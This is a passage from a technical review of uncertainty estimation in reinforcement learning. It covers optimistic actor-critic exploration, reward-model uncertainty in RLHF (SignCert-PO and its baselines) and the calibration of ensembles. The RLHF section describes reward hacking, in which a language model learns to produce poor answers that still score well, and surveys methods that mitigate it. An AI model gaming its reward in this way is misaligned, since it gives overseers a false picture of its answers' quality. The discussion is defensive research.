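The algorithm, OAC, explores by moving towards actions with a high upper bound m + βσ, where β sets the degree of optimism. It trains the policy itself on the lower bound m − βσ.

Suppose the critics predict 10 and 8 at the policy's mean action, with slopes of 1 and −1. The mean prediction is 9 with a slope of 0, and σ is 1 with a slope of 1. At β = 4.66, the value used in the main experiments, the upper bound is 13.66 with a slope of 4.66. The agent therefore explores toward larger action values, where the critics disagree more.

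OAC replaces the upper bound with its linearization at the mean action μ and limits the KL divergence between the exploration policy and the ordinary one to δ. For Gaussian policies with covariance Σ, and g as the slope of the upper bound, the best exploration policy keeps the same covariance and moves its mean to

μ + √(2δ) Σg / √(gᵀΣg)

With one motor, this is a shift of √(2δ) standard deviations uphill, however steep the slope is.

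Ciosek and colleagues write that the KL limit keeps exploration within the range where the linear bound is accurate, but their hyperparameter search chose √(2δ) = 6.86, a shift of nearly seven standard deviations. The trust region of 0.01 used for CPO would allow a shift of 0.14 standard deviations. If the policy's standard deviation were 0.1, OAC would move its mean by 0.69, which is far enough to pass the next peak in the earlier cosine example. The slope can still point towards useful actions, but there is little reason to trust the linear bound at that distance.

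The uncertainty estimate is also crude. Even if the two predictions were independent draws from a normal distribution, σ would be less than a tenth of the true standard deviation about 11% of the time. In practice the critics aren't independent, because both learn from the same target, the lower of their two predictions for the next state. An error in that target can affect both critics without making them disagree.

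OAC nevertheless improved on the best methods of its time. With four training updates per step, it reached a return of 5,033 on the humanoid, compared with 4,586 for soft actor-critic. It also did somewhat better on the ant, did well on the hopper, and matched soft actor-critic on the walker. The HalfCheetah results varied too much to rank the methods. Replacing the upper bound with the lower one while keeping the shift reduced performance on the humanoid but changed little on the other robots, so the uncertainty estimate contributed little there.

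Li, Cheng and colleagues later removed both the KL limit and the linearization in *Off-policy Reinforcement Learning with Optimistic Exploration and Distribution Correction* (2021). They trained a separate exploration network to maximize the upper bound directly. Since its actions could differ greatly from those of the main policy, they reweighted the stored data to match what the main policy would have experienced. The new method beat OAC and soft actor-critic on four of five robots and matched OAC on HalfCheetah. Without the reweighting, performance dropped substantially on the humanoid, walker and hopper. The KL limit had therefore kept the training data relevant to the main policy, as well as keeping the linear bound accurate.

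### Reward models for language models

The last-layer approach is now common in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. With enough training, the language model may produce poor answers that still score well, which researchers call reward hacking. The soft minimum in RVPO guards against failure on one of several reward signals, while the methods below address uncertainty in a single learned signal.

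*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the sign of each answer's advantage A, which is the answer's score minus the average score of several answers to the same prompt. Training makes an answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, so an error that flips the sign pushes the model in the wrong direction.

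They calculate how far the reward model's weights would have to move to flip the sign. To first order in all the weights, the distance is |A| divided by the length of A's gradient. This requires a separate gradient for every answer, which took too much memory even for fairly small reward models. They therefore consider changes only to the final linear layer. If h is an answer's features and h̄ the average for its group, the distance is exactly

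Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

The SignCert-PO algorithm multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the assumed size of the error in the weights. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.5, but their features are 1 and 10 away from the group average. Their Δ values are then 0.5/1 = 0.5 and 0.5/10 = 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first answer keeps 80% of its advantage. The second gets a multiplier of −1, so training makes it less likely even though it scored above average. The algorithm sets ε so that a chosen share of each batch gets a negative multiplier.

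This calculation needs no data from the reward model's training, so a developer can easily use it with someone else's model. In delta-method terms, it assumes that every final weight is equally uncertain. It also has the weakness shown in the staircase example, because an unusual answer with ordinary features gets a large Δ.

The paper also argues against global penalties, which assume a single worst-case error in the final layer for all answers. For a linear layer, the penalty is ε times the length of the average feature vector. Its gradient is one correction to the whole policy, and its effect on an answer does not depend on whether that answer's advantage could easily change sign, so a reliable answer and a doubtful one can receive the same penalty. SignCert-PO instead assumes a separate worst-case error for each answer. This is more cautious than necessary, since a real reward model has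 only one set of weights.

In the experiments, a separate "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. The table shows the percentage of the trained model's answers that it scored above a reference answer. Pythia and Qwen are families of language models, and their sizes are in billions of parameters. Dr.GRPO is the training method without protection, UWO uses three reward models, BSPO changes how the reward model is trained, and AdvPO derives a penalty from last-layer features and the reward model's training data.

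| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1 | Summaries, Qwen 1.5 | Summaries, Pythia 2.8 | Summaries, Qwen 3 | Instructions, Qwen 1.5 | Instructions, Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| UWO | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
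| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings and took about as long per step as Dr.GRPO. Its advantage was largest on the smallest model, whose reward model became inaccurate fastest. On summaries with Qwen 1.5, it did no better than Dr.GRPO, and BSPO did much better. Ono and colleagues used the gold model to choose the settings for every method, which a developer without a reliable judge couldn't do.

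They also checked the shortcut by randomly changing all of the reward model's weights. The rank correlation between Δ and how often the sign stayed the same was 0.72, so the last layer contained much of the information about sensitivity to such changes. This test doesn't cover a reward model that has learned the wrong features.

SignCert-PO still needed the usual KL penalty for moving away from the original language model. When the researchers reduced that penalty to a tenth of its normal strength, quality collapsed both with and without SignCert-PO. They also note that the method deals only with errors in sign. A large error in one answer's score can shift the group average and flip the signs of other answers.

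### Calibration and comparisons with ensembles

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from the spread of several networks' predictions, as BCPPO does with its five critics. The networks can settle on different solutions, so one might learn to avoid yellow edges while another learns to avoid drops in the floor. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls ensembles the de facto gold standard, with better calibration and better detection of unfamiliar inputs than approximate Bayesian methods. It also notes that their apparent advantage narrows when the individual networks are well calibrated.

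Ensembles still fail when all the members make the same mistake. If every staircase in the training data has a yellow edge, all the members may learn to look for yellow. Ono and colleagues cite earlier work on reward models in which ensembles did not prevent reward hacking when every member had learned the same misleading feature.

Schmitt and colleagues compared the delta method with ensembles on a smaller version of GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather. They estimated the uncertainty of quantities such as rainfall and wind power, and measured how well these estimates predicted the forecast errors. Ensembles gave the best estimates on average, but the delta method's were nearly as good and took the least computation. The delta method used only a diagonal matrix, and adjusting the weight of each layer improved its results.

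*RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich, compared four methods of estimating uncertainty in reward models: a Laplace approximation for a linear final layer, an ensemble of small networks on top of a shared language model, an ensemble that adapts all layers, and random dropout of features. The Laplace approximation takes little compute because the final layer is so small. That layer has only about 512 weights in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), which uses the same approximation to choose which answers people should compare.

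All four methods had similar calibration at the two model sizes that RewardUQ examined. The average gap between the predicted probability that people would prefer an answer and how often they did was below 0.1. The error of the confidence bounds was below 0.01, but this measure counts only bounds on the wrong side of the true frequency, so very wide bounds would also score well.

The study distinguished the methods using a score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. The linear layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks did better when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preferences. Both methods depend on fixed features. When those features came from a general-purpose model, both did worse than the methods that adapt the language model, but they improved greatly with features from a model already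 trained to judge answers. This fits the staircase example, since a last-layer estimate can't correct poor features.

*RewardUQ* tested reward models on fixed sets of answers and did not train a language model against them. Good calibration on such a set doesn't guarantee good calibration on the answers that a language model finds by searching for high scores. Easy tests can also hide differences between methods. On a simple artificial dataset in *Can we trust our models?* (2026), none of the Bayesian or ensemble methods was poorly calibrated.

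Critics pose an added difficulty because they learn from their own predictions. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports that methods for learning a critic's uncertainty remain brittle, with separate problems in estimating it, propagating it through time and using it to choose actions. One of the paper's remedies is to specify in advance how quickly predictions may change with the input, which directly controls the critic's uncertainty about unfamiliar states. This improved calibration, but the developer still has to decide which inputs count as similar.
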